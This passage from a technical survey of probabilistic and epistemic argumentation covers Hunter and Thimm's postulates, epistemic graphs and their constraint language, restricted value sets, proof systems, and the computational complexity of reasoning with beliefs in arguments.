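The account so far treats "A" as something that can be true or false. Prakken (2018), in *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure*, objects that probability theory assigns probabilities to the truth of statements or to the outcomes of events, and an argument is in general neither. In one of Prakken's examples, Bart is Dutch, so he presumably likes cycling, so he is presumably healthy. The statement that Bart is healthy is either true or false, but it is unclear what it would mean for the whole argument to be true.

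Hunter and Thimm interpret P(A) as the degree to which the agent believes that the premises of A hold and that its claim follows from them. On this reading, the atom A stands for a statement, true or false, about the argument. An agent can therefore disbelieve an argument and still believe its claim, for example by rejecting the cycling argument while being sure that Bart is healthy.

This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't show that the postulates are right for probabilities of this kind. Prakken tests them by giving the arguments an internal structure. Each argument starts from premises and applies rules such as "Dutch people usually like cycling". Its probability is the probability that all its premises and conclusions, including the intermediate ones, are true. If each step depends only on the one before it, this is the product of the probabilities of the steps.

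Suppose it is certain that Bart is Dutch and each of the two rules has probability 0.7. The argument then has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which violates semi-foundation if nothing attacks the argument. Long arguments built from fairly reliable steps are often weak, and an unattacked argument may be one that nobody knows how to attack. The probability that Bart is healthy can still be above 0.49, because he may be healthy without liking cycling.

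Rationality and coherence can fail too. In another example, 90 per cent of people who live in Denmark speak Danish, but 75 per cent of English-speaking academics who live there don't. For one such academic, the first figure gives a probability of 0.9 to the argument that the person speaks Danish, and the second gives 0.75 to an argument attacking it. These probabilities conflict because the first is based on the assumption that being an English-speaking academic makes no difference, the second is based on the assumption that it does, and no single distribution satisfies both.

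If all the probabilities come from one distribution over statements, coherence holds again for attacks of this kind. The two arguments have contradictory conclusions, so their statements can't all be true together and their probabilities add up to at most 1. For the academic in Denmark, they are 0.25 and 0.75. But some attacks question a step of reasoning without contradicting its conclusion. For example, the argument "the wall looks red, so it is red" faces an attack from "a red lamp is shining on the wall, so its appearance is no guide to its colour". The wall may be both red and lit by a red lamp, so coherence need not hold.

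Prakken concludes that Hunter and Thimm's postulates can't all be minimum conditions for rational belief, which seems right. Coherence is well supported for arguments with contradictory conclusions, but Foundation describes an agent with no doubts beyond those in the graph, and few real agents are like that.

Treating arguments as atoms also hides what they have in common. If B uses A as one of its steps, nobody can reasonably accept B and reject A. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, study a similar loss when uncertain premises and rules make it uncertain which arguments exist. They show that a graph with a plain list of uncertain arguments cannot capture every case without added dependencies such as "if this argument is present, so is that one". In the language of graded belief, p(B ∧ ¬A) =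 0 expresses the same kind of dependency for acceptance.

### Probabilities of labels and of extensions

Another reply to the objection is to state explicitly which event the probability belongs to. Riveret, Baroni and colleagues (2017), in *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation*, assign probabilities to whole labellings of a graph. A being in, A being out and A being undecided are then ordinary events, each with a probability. Their labels can also record whether an argument belongs to the graph, so one framework covers the kinds of uncertainty that the epistemic and constellations approaches treat separately.

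The separate labels also remove an ambiguity in the value 0.5. Suppose one agent is certain that the conflict between the doctor's arguments for diuretics and for betablockers can't be settled, and gives probability 1 to the labelling in which both are undecided. Another agent expects the conflict to be settled and gives each argument a probability of 1/2 of winning. In the epistemic approach, both agents would believe each argument to degree 0.5. With probabilities of labellings, the argument for diuretics is in with probability 0 for the first agent and 1/2 for the second.

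Riveret and colleagues also track which arguments are parts of others. In their example, a scientist runs a program on a distant machine with a solar panel and a battery. The argument that the machine has no power contains an argument that there is no solar power and another that there is no battery power. The whole argument can be believed only if both parts are, so its probability can't exceed that of either part.

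For Thimm and colleagues, the event is an agent's choice of an extension. Suppose a patient's arguments support two extensions, one for surgery and one for long-term medication. If the patient is known to worry about scars, the medication extension gets a higher probability. The probability of an argument is the probability that the chosen extension contains it, so an argument in every extension has probability 1.

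This reading guarantees several of the postulates. A distribution over complete extensions is founded and coherent, and a distribution over stable extensions is also optimistic. But the graph doesn't determine which distribution to use. Over all distributions on complete extensions, the lower probability of an argument is 1 if it belongs to the grounded extension and 0 if it doesn't. For each of the doctor's arguments, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

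### Belief in attacks

An agent may also doubt that one argument really counts against another. Polberg and colleagues describe a radio listener who hears three arguments:

- The economy is doing badly and the rich pay too little tax, so we should raise taxes on the rich.
- Government statistics show that the rich are increasingly moving abroad.
- World Bank data suggest that the economy is improving.

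The second and third arguments attack the first. The listener distrusts World Bank predictions, so belief in the third is low. The listener believes the second, but doesn't see why it should count against raising taxes. Belief in the first can therefore stay high.

Such doubts often arise because people leave premises or conclusions unstated. The speaker presumably meant that higher taxes would drive more rich people away, but the listener may have filled in something else.

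To represent this, Polberg and colleagues add a second distribution, over sets of attacks. Belief in an attack is the total probability of the sets that contain it. Under the amended rationality postulate, if the agent believes both the attacker and the attack to a degree above 0.5, then its belief in the target may be at most 0.5. This is the same as the original postulate when the agent is certain of every attack.

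The values 0.7 and 0.6 for an attacker and its target can now be rational, if the agent believes the attack to a degree of at most 0.5. This describes people like the radio listener more accurately, but it makes the postulate harder to test. Beliefs in arguments alone can never violate it, so an experimenter must also ask people which attacks they recognise.

Polberg and colleagues give one family of postulates in which belief in an attack depends on belief in the attacker, and another in which it does not. Their example for independence is a robbery with two witnesses, one of whom says that the robber fled by car and the other that he fled by bicycle. Anyone can see that these statements conflict, whether or not they trust either witness. Dependence suits graphs built from a logical knowledge base, and its strictest postulate makes belief in an attack equal to belief in the attacker. An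 agent who believes the attacker to degree 0.7 must then believe the attack to degree 0.7, so a belief of 0.6 in the target is irrational again.

Belief in attacks and the constellations approach both allow for attacks that might not hold, but Polberg and colleagues show that neither includes the other. The radio listener keeps all three arguments and both attacks in a single graph and believes them to different degrees, whereas the constellations approach would spread its probabilities over several graphs, each with some of the arguments or attacks missing.

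## What does an epistemic graph add, and how does one reason in it?

Hunter and Thimm's postulates are general rules. A modeller who adopts the rationality postulate applies it to every attack in a graph, whatever the arguments are about and whoever is judging them. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2019) instead lets the modeller write separate constraints for each graph, and for each person if necessary.

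### Two passengers on one train

Jack and Jill are on the same train, and each considers four arguments:

- A: the train will arrive at 2 pm, because that is the time in the timetable;
- B: this service normally arrives a bit late;
- C: the train seems to be travelling slower than normal;
- D: the live travel app lists the train as on time.

Jack takes this train regularly. He sees both B and C as reasons to expect a late arrival, and C matters more to him because it concerns today's journey. He is certain that the app predicts an on-time arrival, but he ignores the prediction because he has found the app unreliable.

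Jill is new to the line. A fellow passenger told her B, which makes her doubt the timetable. She used to commute on a faster line, so she infers from C only that the tracks here are worse. She trusts the app, and as long as she believes D more than B, she believes A.

One can express Jack's view with two constraints, p(A) + p(C) ≤ 1 and p(B) > 0.5 → p(A) ≤ 0.5. Jill's view needs a different one:

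p(D) − p(B) > 0 → p(A) > 0.5.

Suppose both passengers believe B to degree 0.6, C to degree 0.7 and D to degree 1. Jack may then believe A to degree at most 0.3, while Jill must believe it to a degree above 0.5. Since B attacks A and Jill believes both, she violates rationality, although she has a sensible reason for believing A. Removing the attack from her graph would not solve the problem, because B would count against A again if she stopped trusting the app.

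The passengers differ partly in how they fill in unstated conclusions. Jack completes C with "so the train will be late", and Jill completes it with "so the tracks must be worse here".

Even one person may need different constraints for two graphs of the same shape. Hunter and colleagues cite an experiment by Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren that used one story about conflicting weather forecasts and another about a salesman and a mechanic who disagree over a used car. People judged the two stories differently, although both have the same formal representation.

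People also have reasons that the graph leaves out, and they make mistakes. In another example, a computer system tries to persuade people to stop smoking. One smoker, Rachel, rejects its suggestion of yoga classes because she uses a wheelchair, which the system doesn't know. Another, Robin, worries about any change in weight and raises two conflicting objections. To predict what Rachel and Robin will say, a system needs constraints that match their actual beliefs, even where those beliefs look unreasonable.

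An epistemic graph consists of a labelled argument graph and a set of constraints. A plus sign on an arrow stands for support, a minus sign for attack, and a star for an influence that is neither. Hunter illustrates the star with three arguments about a dish: it tastes good (A), it tastes salty (B) and it tastes sweet (C). Someone who likes salty food and sweet food, but not the combination, must believe A when they believe exactly one of B and C. When they believe both, the constraint p(B) > 0.5 ∧ p(C) > 0.5 → p(A) ≤ 0.5 rules out belief in A.

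Saltiness counts in favor of the dish when the dish is not sweet and against it when the dish is sweet, so neither a plus nor a minus label would be right.

### The epistemic language

The language for constraints has four layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| term | a Boolean combination of arguments | B ∨ C |
| operational formula | probabilities of terms, added or subtracted | p(D) − p(B ∨ C) |
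| epistemic atom | an operational formula compared with a number from 0 to 1 | p(D) − p(B ∨ C) > 0 |
| epistemic formula | a Boolean combination of epistemic atoms | p(D) − p(B ∨ C) > 0 → p(A) > 0.5 |

The comparison may be =, ≠, ≥, ≤, > or <. A constraint is an epistemic formula that mentions at least one argument.

The definitions of satisfying distribution and entailment are the same as for linear weight formulas, with sets of arguments as the possible worlds.

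In *A Model-based Theorem Prover for Epistemic Graphs for Argumentation*, Hunter and Polberg say of the train graph that if B or C is believed, then A is disbelieved. Their formula for this constraint, p(B ∧ C) > 0.5 → p(A) < 0.5, is much weaker. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.4 to accepting B without C, 0.4 to accepting C without B, and 0.2 to accepting both. The agent believes each argument to degree 0.6 but their conjunction only to degree 0.2, so the formula leaves belief in A unrestricted. A formula closer to the words puts the "or" between two separate probability conditions, as in p(B) > 0.5 ∨ p(C) > 0.5 → p(A) < 0.5.

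### Conversion from linear weight formulas

The epistemic language seems poorer than the language of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, because it has no coefficients and allows no bound above 1 or below 0. But it can express every linear weight formula with rational coefficients. Take

p(A) + 0.5p(B) ≥ 1.

1. Multiply by 2 to remove the fraction: 2p(A) + p(B) ≥ 2.
2. Write the coefficient 2 as a repetition: p(A) + p(A) + p(B) ≥ 2.
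3. The bound 2 is too large, so subtract two copies of p(true), each of which equals 1: p(A) + p(A) + p(B) − p(true) − p(true) ≥ 0.

Here "true" abbreviates the term A ∨ ¬A. In the running example, P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6. The left side of the original inequality is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, and the left side of the converted inequality is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 − 2 = 0, so both inequalities hold.

The same steps work for any inequality with rational numbers. For a negative bound, one adds copies of p(true) instead of subtracting them. An operational formula cannot begin with a minus sign, but one can put p(false), which is 0, in front of it. Boolean combinations carry over unchanged. Conversely, an epistemic formula with rational bounds is already a linear weight formula, once one writes out the abbreviations for the other comparisons.

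The two languages can therefore define exactly the same sets of distributions. The axioms of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo prove every valid epistemic formula, and satisfiability is again NP-complete. The only drawback is that epistemic formulas can be longer, since a coefficient of 1,000 has to be written as a thousand copies of a term, but few constraints on arguments would need such a large coefficient.

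An epistemic graph uses an existing kind of formula for a new purpose, which is to describe how one person's beliefs in arguments depend on one another. It does not add expressive power.

### Restricted value sets

People rarely report their beliefs as precise numbers. Opinion surveys often use a Likert scale, which typically has 5 to 11 answers. Five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" correspond naturally to the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

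Hunter and colleagues define a restricted value set as a finite set of rational numbers between 0 and 1 such that, for any members x and y, the set contains x + y if that is at most 1 and x − y if that is at least 0. The survey scale meets this definition. The set {0, 0.5, 0.75, 1} does not, because it lacks 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The set {0, 0.9} does, but it is useless for probabilities because no sum of its members equals 1. The useful sets are those that contain 1, and they all have the same form.

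**Claim.** A restricted value set that contains 1 is {0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1} for some whole number n.

**Proof.** Let d be the smallest positive member. Take any member x and subtract d as many times as possible without going below 0. Each result is in the set, so the final remainder is too. That remainder is smaller than d, and d is the smallest positive member, so the remainder is 0. Every member is therefore a multiple of d. In particular, 1 = nd for some whole number n, so d = 1/n. Adding d to itself repeatedly shows that every multiple of 1/n up to 1 is in the set. ∎

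A restricted distribution gives every possible world a value from the set. The values for compound terms are sums of these values, so they also belong to the set. With the survey scale, such a distribution divides belief into four shares of 0.25 and assigns each share to one world.

This restricts beliefs more than the survey does. Someone might believe each of two unrelated arguments to degree 0.25 and treat them as independent. Both degrees are on the scale, but the probability of accepting both arguments is 1/16, which is not on the scale, so a restricted distribution has to make it 0 or 0.25.

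Restricting the bounds in the formulas matters much less than restricting the distributions. The conversion above always produces a formula with the bound 0, which belongs to every non-empty restricted value set. So even with the values {0, 0.5, 1}, a formula can express that belief in A is at least 0.7, using ten copies of p(A) and seven of p(true). When beliefs can take only these three values, that formula is equivalent to p(A) = 1.

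### Conclusions that depend on the scale

Restricted entailment considers only restricted distributions, which makes more conclusions follow. With the values {0, 0.5, 1},

p(A) ≠ 0.5 entails p(A) = 0 ∨ p(A) = 1,

because no other values are left. Without the restriction, a distribution with P(A) = 0.9 satisfies the premise but not the conclusion. The inference already fails on the five-point scale, where P(A) can be 0.75.

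Any inference that is valid without the restriction is also valid with it, since restricted distributions are still distributions. Similarly, an inference that is valid on one scale is valid on any scale with a subset of its values. For example, every inference that is valid with quarters is valid with halves. This doesn't hold between quarters and tenths, since 0.25 is missing from the tenths and 0.1 from the quarters.

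Hunter and colleagues treat the value set as an extra premise, and compare it to the assumption that a database lists every fact of a certain kind. They also note that, for given formulas, some value set makes the restricted and unrestricted answers agree. This follows from the small-model theorem. If the premises do not entail the conclusion, some distribution with rational probabilities is a counterexample. These probabilities have a common denominator n, so the counterexample appears on any scale whose number of steps is a multiple of n. The theorem keeps the number of digits in n small, but n can still be far larger than the number of answer options on any questionnaire.

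### The proof rules

Hunter and colleagues give a proof system for the restricted language. Its rules fall into five groups.

| Group | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| basic | every probability is between 0 and 1; a tautology has probability 1 and a contradiction 0 |
| probabilistic | p(α ∨ β) − p(α) − p(β) + p(α ∧ β) = 0 |
| subject | replacing a term with a logically weaker or stronger one, where this preserves the inequality |
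| enumeration | replacing an inequality with a list of the allowed values that satisfy it, and the reverse |
| propositional | all inferences of ordinary propositional logic, with epistemic atoms in place of propositions |

A subject rule allows, for example, the step from p(B) − p(A ∧ C) > 0.25 to p(B ∨ D) − p(A ∧ C) > 0.25. Since B implies B ∨ D, the replacement cannot lower the left side. A subtracted term can instead be replaced by a formula that implies it.

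The enumeration rules do the work that the axioms called Ineq do in the system of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo. On the scale {0, 0.5, 1}, for instance, they turn p(A) + p(B) − p(C) = 1 into a disjunction with six cases, one for each combination of allowed values that makes the equation true:

| p(A) | p(B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
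| 1 | 1 | 1 |

After that no arithmetic remains, and propositional logic can handle the cases.

The following derivation uses the five-point scale. Its premises are p(B) > 0.5 and p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1, the coherence condition for an attack between A and B.

1. p(B) = 0.75 ∨ p(B) = 1, by enumeration from p(B) > 0.5.
2. Enumeration turns p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1 into a disjunction of fifteen cases, each giving a value to p(A) and a value to p(B).
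3. No term can have two different values, so only three of the fifteen cases are compatible with line 1. They give p(A) and p(B) the values 0 and 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75, or 0 and 1.
4. p(A) = 0 ∨ p(A) = 0.25, by propositional logic.
5. p(A) ≤ 0.25, by enumeration in reverse.

Without the restriction, the same premises entail only p(A) < 0.5, since an agent could believe A to degree 0.4 and B to degree 0.6. The sharper conclusion therefore relies on the scale describing the person's beliefs and not just the answers they could choose from.

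The system is sound and complete for restricted entailment, so it proves exactly the conclusions that follow. The completeness proof relies on there being only finitely many restricted distributions. Each has a formula that describes it exactly by giving the probability of every world. Every restricted formula is then equivalent to the disjunction of the descriptions of its satisfying distributions, and the rules can prove the equivalence. On the scale {0, 0.5, 1} there are ten distributions over two arguments, and p(A ∨ B) > 0.5 is equivalent to a disjunction of six descriptions. Once the premises and the conclusion are both in this form, the entailment holds exactly when every description in the premises' disjunction is also in the conclusion's. As in other finite-range logics, completeness also holds for infinite sets of premises.

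### What the translation into propositional logic costs

Hunter and colleagues also prove that the restricted language is equivalent to propositional logic. To translate a propositional formula into the epistemic language, they use the values {0, 1} and replace each atom a with p(a) = 1. For the other direction, they introduce a new propositional atom for each restricted distribution. An epistemic formula becomes the disjunction of the atoms for the distributions that satisfy it, and extra premises ensure that exactly one of the new atoms is true.

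The number of atoms grows very quickly. Hunter and Polberg calculate it by counting the ways to divide n equal shares among the 2ᵏ worlds for k arguments, which gives the binomial coefficient

C(n + 2ᵏ − 1, n).

| Arguments | Values | Restricted distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 35 |
| 5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 52,360 |
| 10 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | about 46 billion |

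With five arguments, the constraint p(A) ≥ 0.5 becomes a disjunction of 35,428 atoms. Ruling out each pair of atoms separately takes about 1.4 billion extra premises.

This overhead comes from the particular translation and is avoidable. On the five-point scale, a distribution assigns four shares of belief to worlds, and one can describe the world for each share separately. Each argument gets four atoms. For argument A these are A₁ to A₄, where A₁ is true if the world with the first share contains A. Then p(A) ≥ 0.5 means that at least two of A's four atoms are true, and p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1 means that at most four of the eight atoms for A and B are true. For a compound term, one counts the shares whose worlds make the term true.

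Five arguments now need 20 atoms instead of 52,360. Propositional formulas can express counts like these, and their length grows only polynomially with the number of atoms. A finer scale makes the formulas longer, since a scale of thousandths needs a thousand atoms for each argument, but the translation stays small for survey scales.

### Do the arrows do any work?

The definition of entailment uses the constraints and the distributions, but not the arrows, so deleting or reversing every arrow in an epistemic graph would not change what follows from its constraints. One could object that, with constraints this free, the graph is only illustrative.

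The arrows cannot be recovered from the constraints either. Hunter and colleagues give the example p(A) < 0.5 ∨ p(B) < 0.5, which suits an attack by A on B as well as an attack by B on A. Constraints can also connect arguments that have no arrow between them. Suppose C supports B and B attacks A, with the constraints

- p(C) > 0.5 → p(B) > 0.5;
- p(B) > 0.5 → p(A) ≤ 0.5.

The propositional rules alone then give p(C) > 0.5 → p(A) ≤ 0.5, although no arrow joins C to A.

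The objection does not apply to graphs governed by the old postulates. The rationality postulate, for example, produces one constraint for each attack, so adding or removing an arrow changes what the agent may believe. Epistemic graphs include these cases but don't require the constraints to come from the arrows. Hunter and colleagues provide ways to compare the constraints with the arrows.

#### Coverage

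Coverage measures whether the constraints restrict belief in an argument at all. Consider a graph whose constraints require the agent to believe A, and to disbelieve B if it believes A. If the agent disbelieves B and believes C, it may not believe D. If it does not believe C, it must believe D.

An argument has default coverage if the constraints rule out at least one degree of belief in it. Here A and B have default coverage, since neither can have degree 0.5. C and D do not, because each can have any degree from 0 to 1. But every choice of degree for C rules out some degrees for D, so C fully covers D, and D fully covers C in the same way. Coverage is partial if only some choices have this effect.

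A similar test applies to arrows. An arrow is effective if changing belief in its source can change which degrees of belief are possible for its target while belief in certain other arguments is held fixed. In Hunter and colleagues' graph of arguments about dental check-ups, one argument is labelled as an attacker of another, but no constraint mentions the attacker, so its arrow has no effect on what the patient may believe. The patient may ignore that argument, or the modeller may not yet know how the patient reacts to it. The graph is useful here because the modeller can see from it which argument to ask the patient about.

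#### Types of relation

One can also work out from the constraints whether a relation is an attack or a support. Hunter and colleagues call a relation an attack if, whenever the constraints and the fixed beliefs keep the target's degree at or below 0.5, they still do so after the source's degree is changed to one above 0.5. Their definition of support replaces "at or below 0.5" with "at or above 0.5". A relation that has some effect but meets neither definition is dependent, which corresponds to the star.

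Whether a relation counts as support or attack can depend on which constraints one considers. In one example, B supports A, but B also supports D, and D attacks A. The relation from B to A is a support under the constraints that directly connect them, but an attack under all the constraints together, because believing B requires believing D, which in turn requires disbelieving A. Both answers are reasonable, since the first concerns B's direct influence on A and the second its overall influence.

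Less reassuringly, the direct influence depends on how one writes the constraints. Hunter and colleagues point out that one can replace the constraints about D with an equivalent formula that implies that believing both B and D requires disbelieving A. That looks like a joint attack by B and D, so someone studying B's direct influence on A might now include it. The classification may therefore change even though the same distributions satisfy the constraints.

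#### Coherence

A labelling is consistent with the constraints if each arrow's label matches a type that the relation has for some choice of constraints and fixed beliefs. This test is too easy to pass, since it can accept both a plus and a minus for the same arrow. For example, the constraint p(A) > 0.5 → p(B) ≤ 0.5 describes an ordinary attack and meets the definition of attack. But it also meets the definition of support vacuously, because it never forces belief in B to be at least 0.5.

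A stronger version of the test removes this loophole. For support, it also requires at least one case in which the constraints force belief in the target to be 0.5 or more. The example then counts only as an attack, so a plus on its arrow would be a mistake.

The objection is therefore correct about entailment, but the graph can still serve as a separate source of information. For example, the graph might come from a legal text and the constraints from a reader of it, and a mismatch could then show that the reader has misunderstood something. If a modeller requires every label to pass the stronger test, the arrows also limit which constraints are acceptable. Hunter and colleagues leave open whether to change the graph or the constraints when the two conflict. That seems right, since the answer depends on which of them the modeller has better reason to trust.

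### Abstract dialectical frameworks

Abstract dialectical frameworks, which Gerhard Brewka and Stefan Woltran introduced in 2010, also allow a separate rule for each argument. This rule, called an acceptance condition, is a propositional formula about the argument's parents, which are the arguments with arrows to it. If E has the condition A ∧ B, one should accept E exactly when one accepts both A and B. Some parents may be undecided. In a complete labelling, an argument is true if its condition is true under every way of settling the undecided parents as true or false, false if its condition is false under every way, and undecided otherwise.

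Epistemic constraints can imitate such conditions. For E, Hunter and colleagues use

- p(E) > 0.5 ↔ p(A) > 0.5 ∧ p(B) > 0.5;
- p(E) < 0.5 ↔ p(A) < 0.5 ∨ p(B) < 0.5.

In the example with five arguments, the solutions that use only the degrees 0, 0.5 and 1 correspond exactly to the framework's three complete labellings.

They add that a translation for every kind of condition may be more complicated. For example, suppose an argument X has the condition A ∨ ¬A, and A is undecided. The condition is true whether A is true or false, so X is true in the framework. The corresponding constraint is p(X) > 0.5 ↔ p(A) > 0.5 ∨ p(A) < 0.5. With P(A) = 0.5, its right side is false, so the agent cannot believe X. Simplifying the condition to "true" before translating it fixes this case.

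Acceptance conditions are more rigid than epistemic constraints. Every argument must have an acceptance condition, which may mention only the argument's parents and fully determines the argument's status once the status of every parent is known. A constraint such as p(A) > 0.5 → p(B) < 0.5 leaves a range of degrees open for B, and places no limit on B when the agent doesn't believe A. This flexibility is convenient for describing someone whose reasoning we know only in part. The arrows in a dialectical framework, however, always have a definite function, which is to determine which arguments a condition may mention.

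Epistemic constraints can also distinguish degrees of belief that a three-valued labelling merges. In another example from Hunter and colleagues, a student, Mark, decides which universities to apply to according to how strongly he believes that his grades will be good. As that belief rises from 0 to 1, he first rejects his third choice, then applies to it, and finally rejects it again in favour of better universities. He rejects it at degree 0.1 and applies to it at degree 0.4, although both degrees count as disbelief.

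### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network also combines a graph with probabilities. Its nodes are variables, which may stand for statements that are true or false, and its arrows form no cycles. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents. The arrows also encode independence assumptions, which together with the tables determine a single distribution over all the variables.

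Unlike a Bayesian network, an epistemic graph usually has many satisfying distributions and may contain cycles, such as two arguments that attack each other. Hunter and colleagues intend epistemic graphs to describe how people actually reason, including when they are wrong, whereas they regard Bayesian networks as models of how people should reason.

Epistemic graphs also differ from Bayesian networks in how beliefs change. In a Bayesian network, one learns a variable's definite value and conditions on it, whereas in an epistemic graph one can lower belief in an argument from 0.7 to 0.3 without becoming certain of anything. The constraints then limit what the other beliefs can be.

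The independence assumptions make a Bayesian network compact. If thirty true-or-false variables have at most two parents each, the tables contain at most 120 numbers, although there are more than a billion possible worlds. Epistemic formulas have no products, so they cannot express independence in general. They can describe one particular network whose numbers are all known, but only at great length. By the argument behind the small-model theorem, any satisfiable set of k inequalities has a solution in which at most k + 1 worlds have positive probability. So if a network gives positive probability to all 2³⁰ worlds, a formula that only its distribution satisfies must contain at least 2³⁰ − 1 inequalities.

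## How are beliefs in arguments computed and updated?

A belief distribution over n arguments assigns a probability to each of 2ⁿ possible worlds, but postulates such as coherence involve only the probabilities of single arguments. Potyka showed in *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* (2018) that computations with such constraints can use one number per argument instead of one per world.

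### One unknown for each argument

A linear atomic constraint compares a weighted sum of probabilities of single arguments with a number, using ≤, ≥ or =. Coherence, foundation and semi-optimism have this form. Rationality does not, because it contains an "if", and neither does p(A ∧ B) = 0, because it uses the probability of a conjunction of two arguments.

Any numbers between 0 and 1 can serve as degrees of belief in single arguments, because some probability distribution over worlds (sets of accepted arguments) always yields them. One such distribution treats the arguments as independent. For P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6, it gives 0.42 to {A, B}, 0.28 to {A}, 0.18 to {B} and 0.12 to the empty set. In general, the probability of a world is the product of P(X) for every argument X it accepts and 1 − P(X) for every argument X it rejects.

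The proof uses independence only to show that a distribution exists. The agent need not treat the arguments as independent, because all distributions that assign the same probability to each argument satisfy the same linear atomic constraints. A set of these constraints is therefore satisfiable exactly when n numbers between 0 and 1 satisfy the inequalities, which is a linear programme with n unknowns. The same programme can be used to compute the lowest and highest possible belief in an argument. Both tasks take polynomial time, although earlier authors had conjectured that they were intractable because they resemble probabilistic satisfiability.

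Suppose a juror is weighing four arguments about a burglary:

- G: the defendant was at the house that night, so the defendant is the burglar;
- W: a neighbour recognised the defendant at the house;
- D: it was too dark to recognise anyone;
- L: the defendant was at home, because a friend says so.

W supports G, L attacks G, and D attacks W. The juror believes L to degree 0.2 and D to a degree between 0.3 and 0.5. The constraints are p(W) + p(D) = 1, p(G) + p(L) ≤ 1 and p(G) ≥ p(W) − p(L). Belief in W then lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and belief in G lies between 0.3 and 0.8, which is too wide an interval for a verdict. If the juror learns that a street lamp was working and belief in D drops to 0, belief in W rises to 1 and belief in G becomes exactly 0.8.

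When constraints conflict, a similar programme measures the conflict by minimising the total amount by which the inequalities are violated. For example, the minimum is 0.3 if the constraints are coherence, a belief of 0.7 in an attacker and a belief of 0.6 in its target. The minimum is 0 exactly when the constraints are satisfiable.

Potyka also defines postulates for support that mirror the ones for attack. Support-coherence requires belief in an argument to be at least as strong as belief in each of its supporters. The sceptical postulate requires an argument without supporters to have probability 0. It conflicts with foundation if some argument has neither attackers nor supporters, because foundation gives that argument probability 1.

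Potyka's Java library ProBabble usually solves problems with thousands of arguments in a few hundred milliseconds. A programme with an unknown for every world takes that long to solve with only 10 to 15 arguments.

### Where the problem becomes hard again

Suppose we add p(A ∧ B) = 0.2 to the degrees 0.7 and 0.6. Each number lies between 0 and 1, but no distribution has all three, because the conjunction must have probability at least 0.3. One might hope to repair the method by adding Fréchet's limits for every pair of arguments. With three arguments this no longer works. Let A, B and C each have degree 0.5, and suppose that

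- the agent accepts A and B together or not at all;
- the agent accepts B and C together or not at all;
- the agent accepts exactly one of A and C.

For each pair, some distribution fits, but no distribution fits all three, because the first two conditions imply that A and C also go together. Potyka proves that no polynomial-size set of linear conditions can exclude every conflict of this kind, unless all problems in NP have polynomial-time algorithms. Satisfiability is NP-complete when probability terms may contain disjunctions or conjunctions of two literals, as the colouring problem showed.

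Joining linear atomic constraints with "or" also makes the problem NP-complete, even when each inequality mentions at most two arguments. Potyka left open the complexity of the case where each inequality in a disjunction mentions only one argument. This case matters because the rationality condition, p(A) ≤ 0.5 ∨ p(B) ≤ 0.5, has this form.

How hard the problem is depends on the other constraints. If no inequality mentions more than one argument, it can be solved in polynomial time. It is then enough to decide on which side of each threshold a belief falls, and the constraints on these decisions are clauses with at most two literals, whose satisfiability can be checked efficiently.

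If the other constraints may contain sums, however, rationality makes the problem NP-complete. To see why, take any propositional formula made of three-literal clauses. For each of its atoms, introduce two arguments T and F that attack each other, and require p(T) + p(F) = 1.5. By rationality, at most one of them can have a degree above 0.5, so one has degree 0.5 and the other has degree 1. Read p(T) = 1 as "the atom is true" and p(F) = 1 as "the atom is false". A clause such as a ∨ b ∨ ¬c then becomes

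p(Tₐ) + p(T_b) + p(F_c) ≥ 2,

which fails only when all three literals are false and the sum is 1.5. The constraints are satisfiable exactly when the formula is. Rationality may describe people more flexibly than coherence does, but it is harder to compute with.

Compound formulas raise a similar problem, since even without constraints, finding the upper bound on a formula's probability is as hard as propositional satisfiability. Conjunctions are an exception, because Fréchet's limits supply a method for computing their bounds in polynomial time from linear atomic constraints, which Potyka had left as an open problem. If k arguments have given degrees, their conjunction can have any probability from the larger of 0 and the sum of the degrees minus (k − 1) up to the smallest degree. All distributions with those degrees satisfy the same constraints, so both limits are attainable. Finding the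 best bounds over all permitted degrees is again a small linear programme.

Potyka instead computes a single value for a conjunction, using the distribution with the greatest entropy. Under linear atomic constraints, this distribution makes all arguments independent, so the value is the product of the conjuncts' probabilities. The result can be odd. If A attacks B, coherence holds and p(A) = 0.8, maximum entropy gives B degree 0.2 and accepting both probability 0.16. Conditioning on A then leaves belief in B at 0.2, as if A did not attack B. Adding the constraint p(A) = 1 and recomputing the distribution avoids this, because belief in B then falls to 0.

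### Solvers for survey scales

Linear programming doesn't directly help when beliefs are limited to a restricted value set, because its solutions may include values outside the set. The restriction also makes it computationally hard to decide whether linear atomic constraints can be satisfied, because they can encode propositional clauses. If the allowed values are multiples of 1/n, the constraint p(A) ≤ 1/n leaves only 0 and 1/n, which can stand for false and true. With the same bound on p(B) and p(C), the constraint p(A) + p(B) − p(C) ≥ 0 expresses the clause a ∨ b ∨ ¬c.

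Hunter and Polberg's 2019 prover lists every restricted distribution. It finds the ones that satisfy each inequality, then takes intersections for "and", unions for "or" and complements for "not". The premises entail the conclusion if every distribution that satisfies them also satisfies the conclusion. With two arguments and the values 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, there are ten distributions. Seven satisfy the coherence constraint, p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1, and nine satisfy the rationality constraint, p(A) > 0.5 → p(B) ≤ 0.5. All seven are among the nine, so coherence entails rationality, but not the reverse.

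The method is transparent but slow. On a laptop, with the five-point scale, Hunter and Polberg measured these times for generating the distributions:

| Arguments | Restricted distributions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
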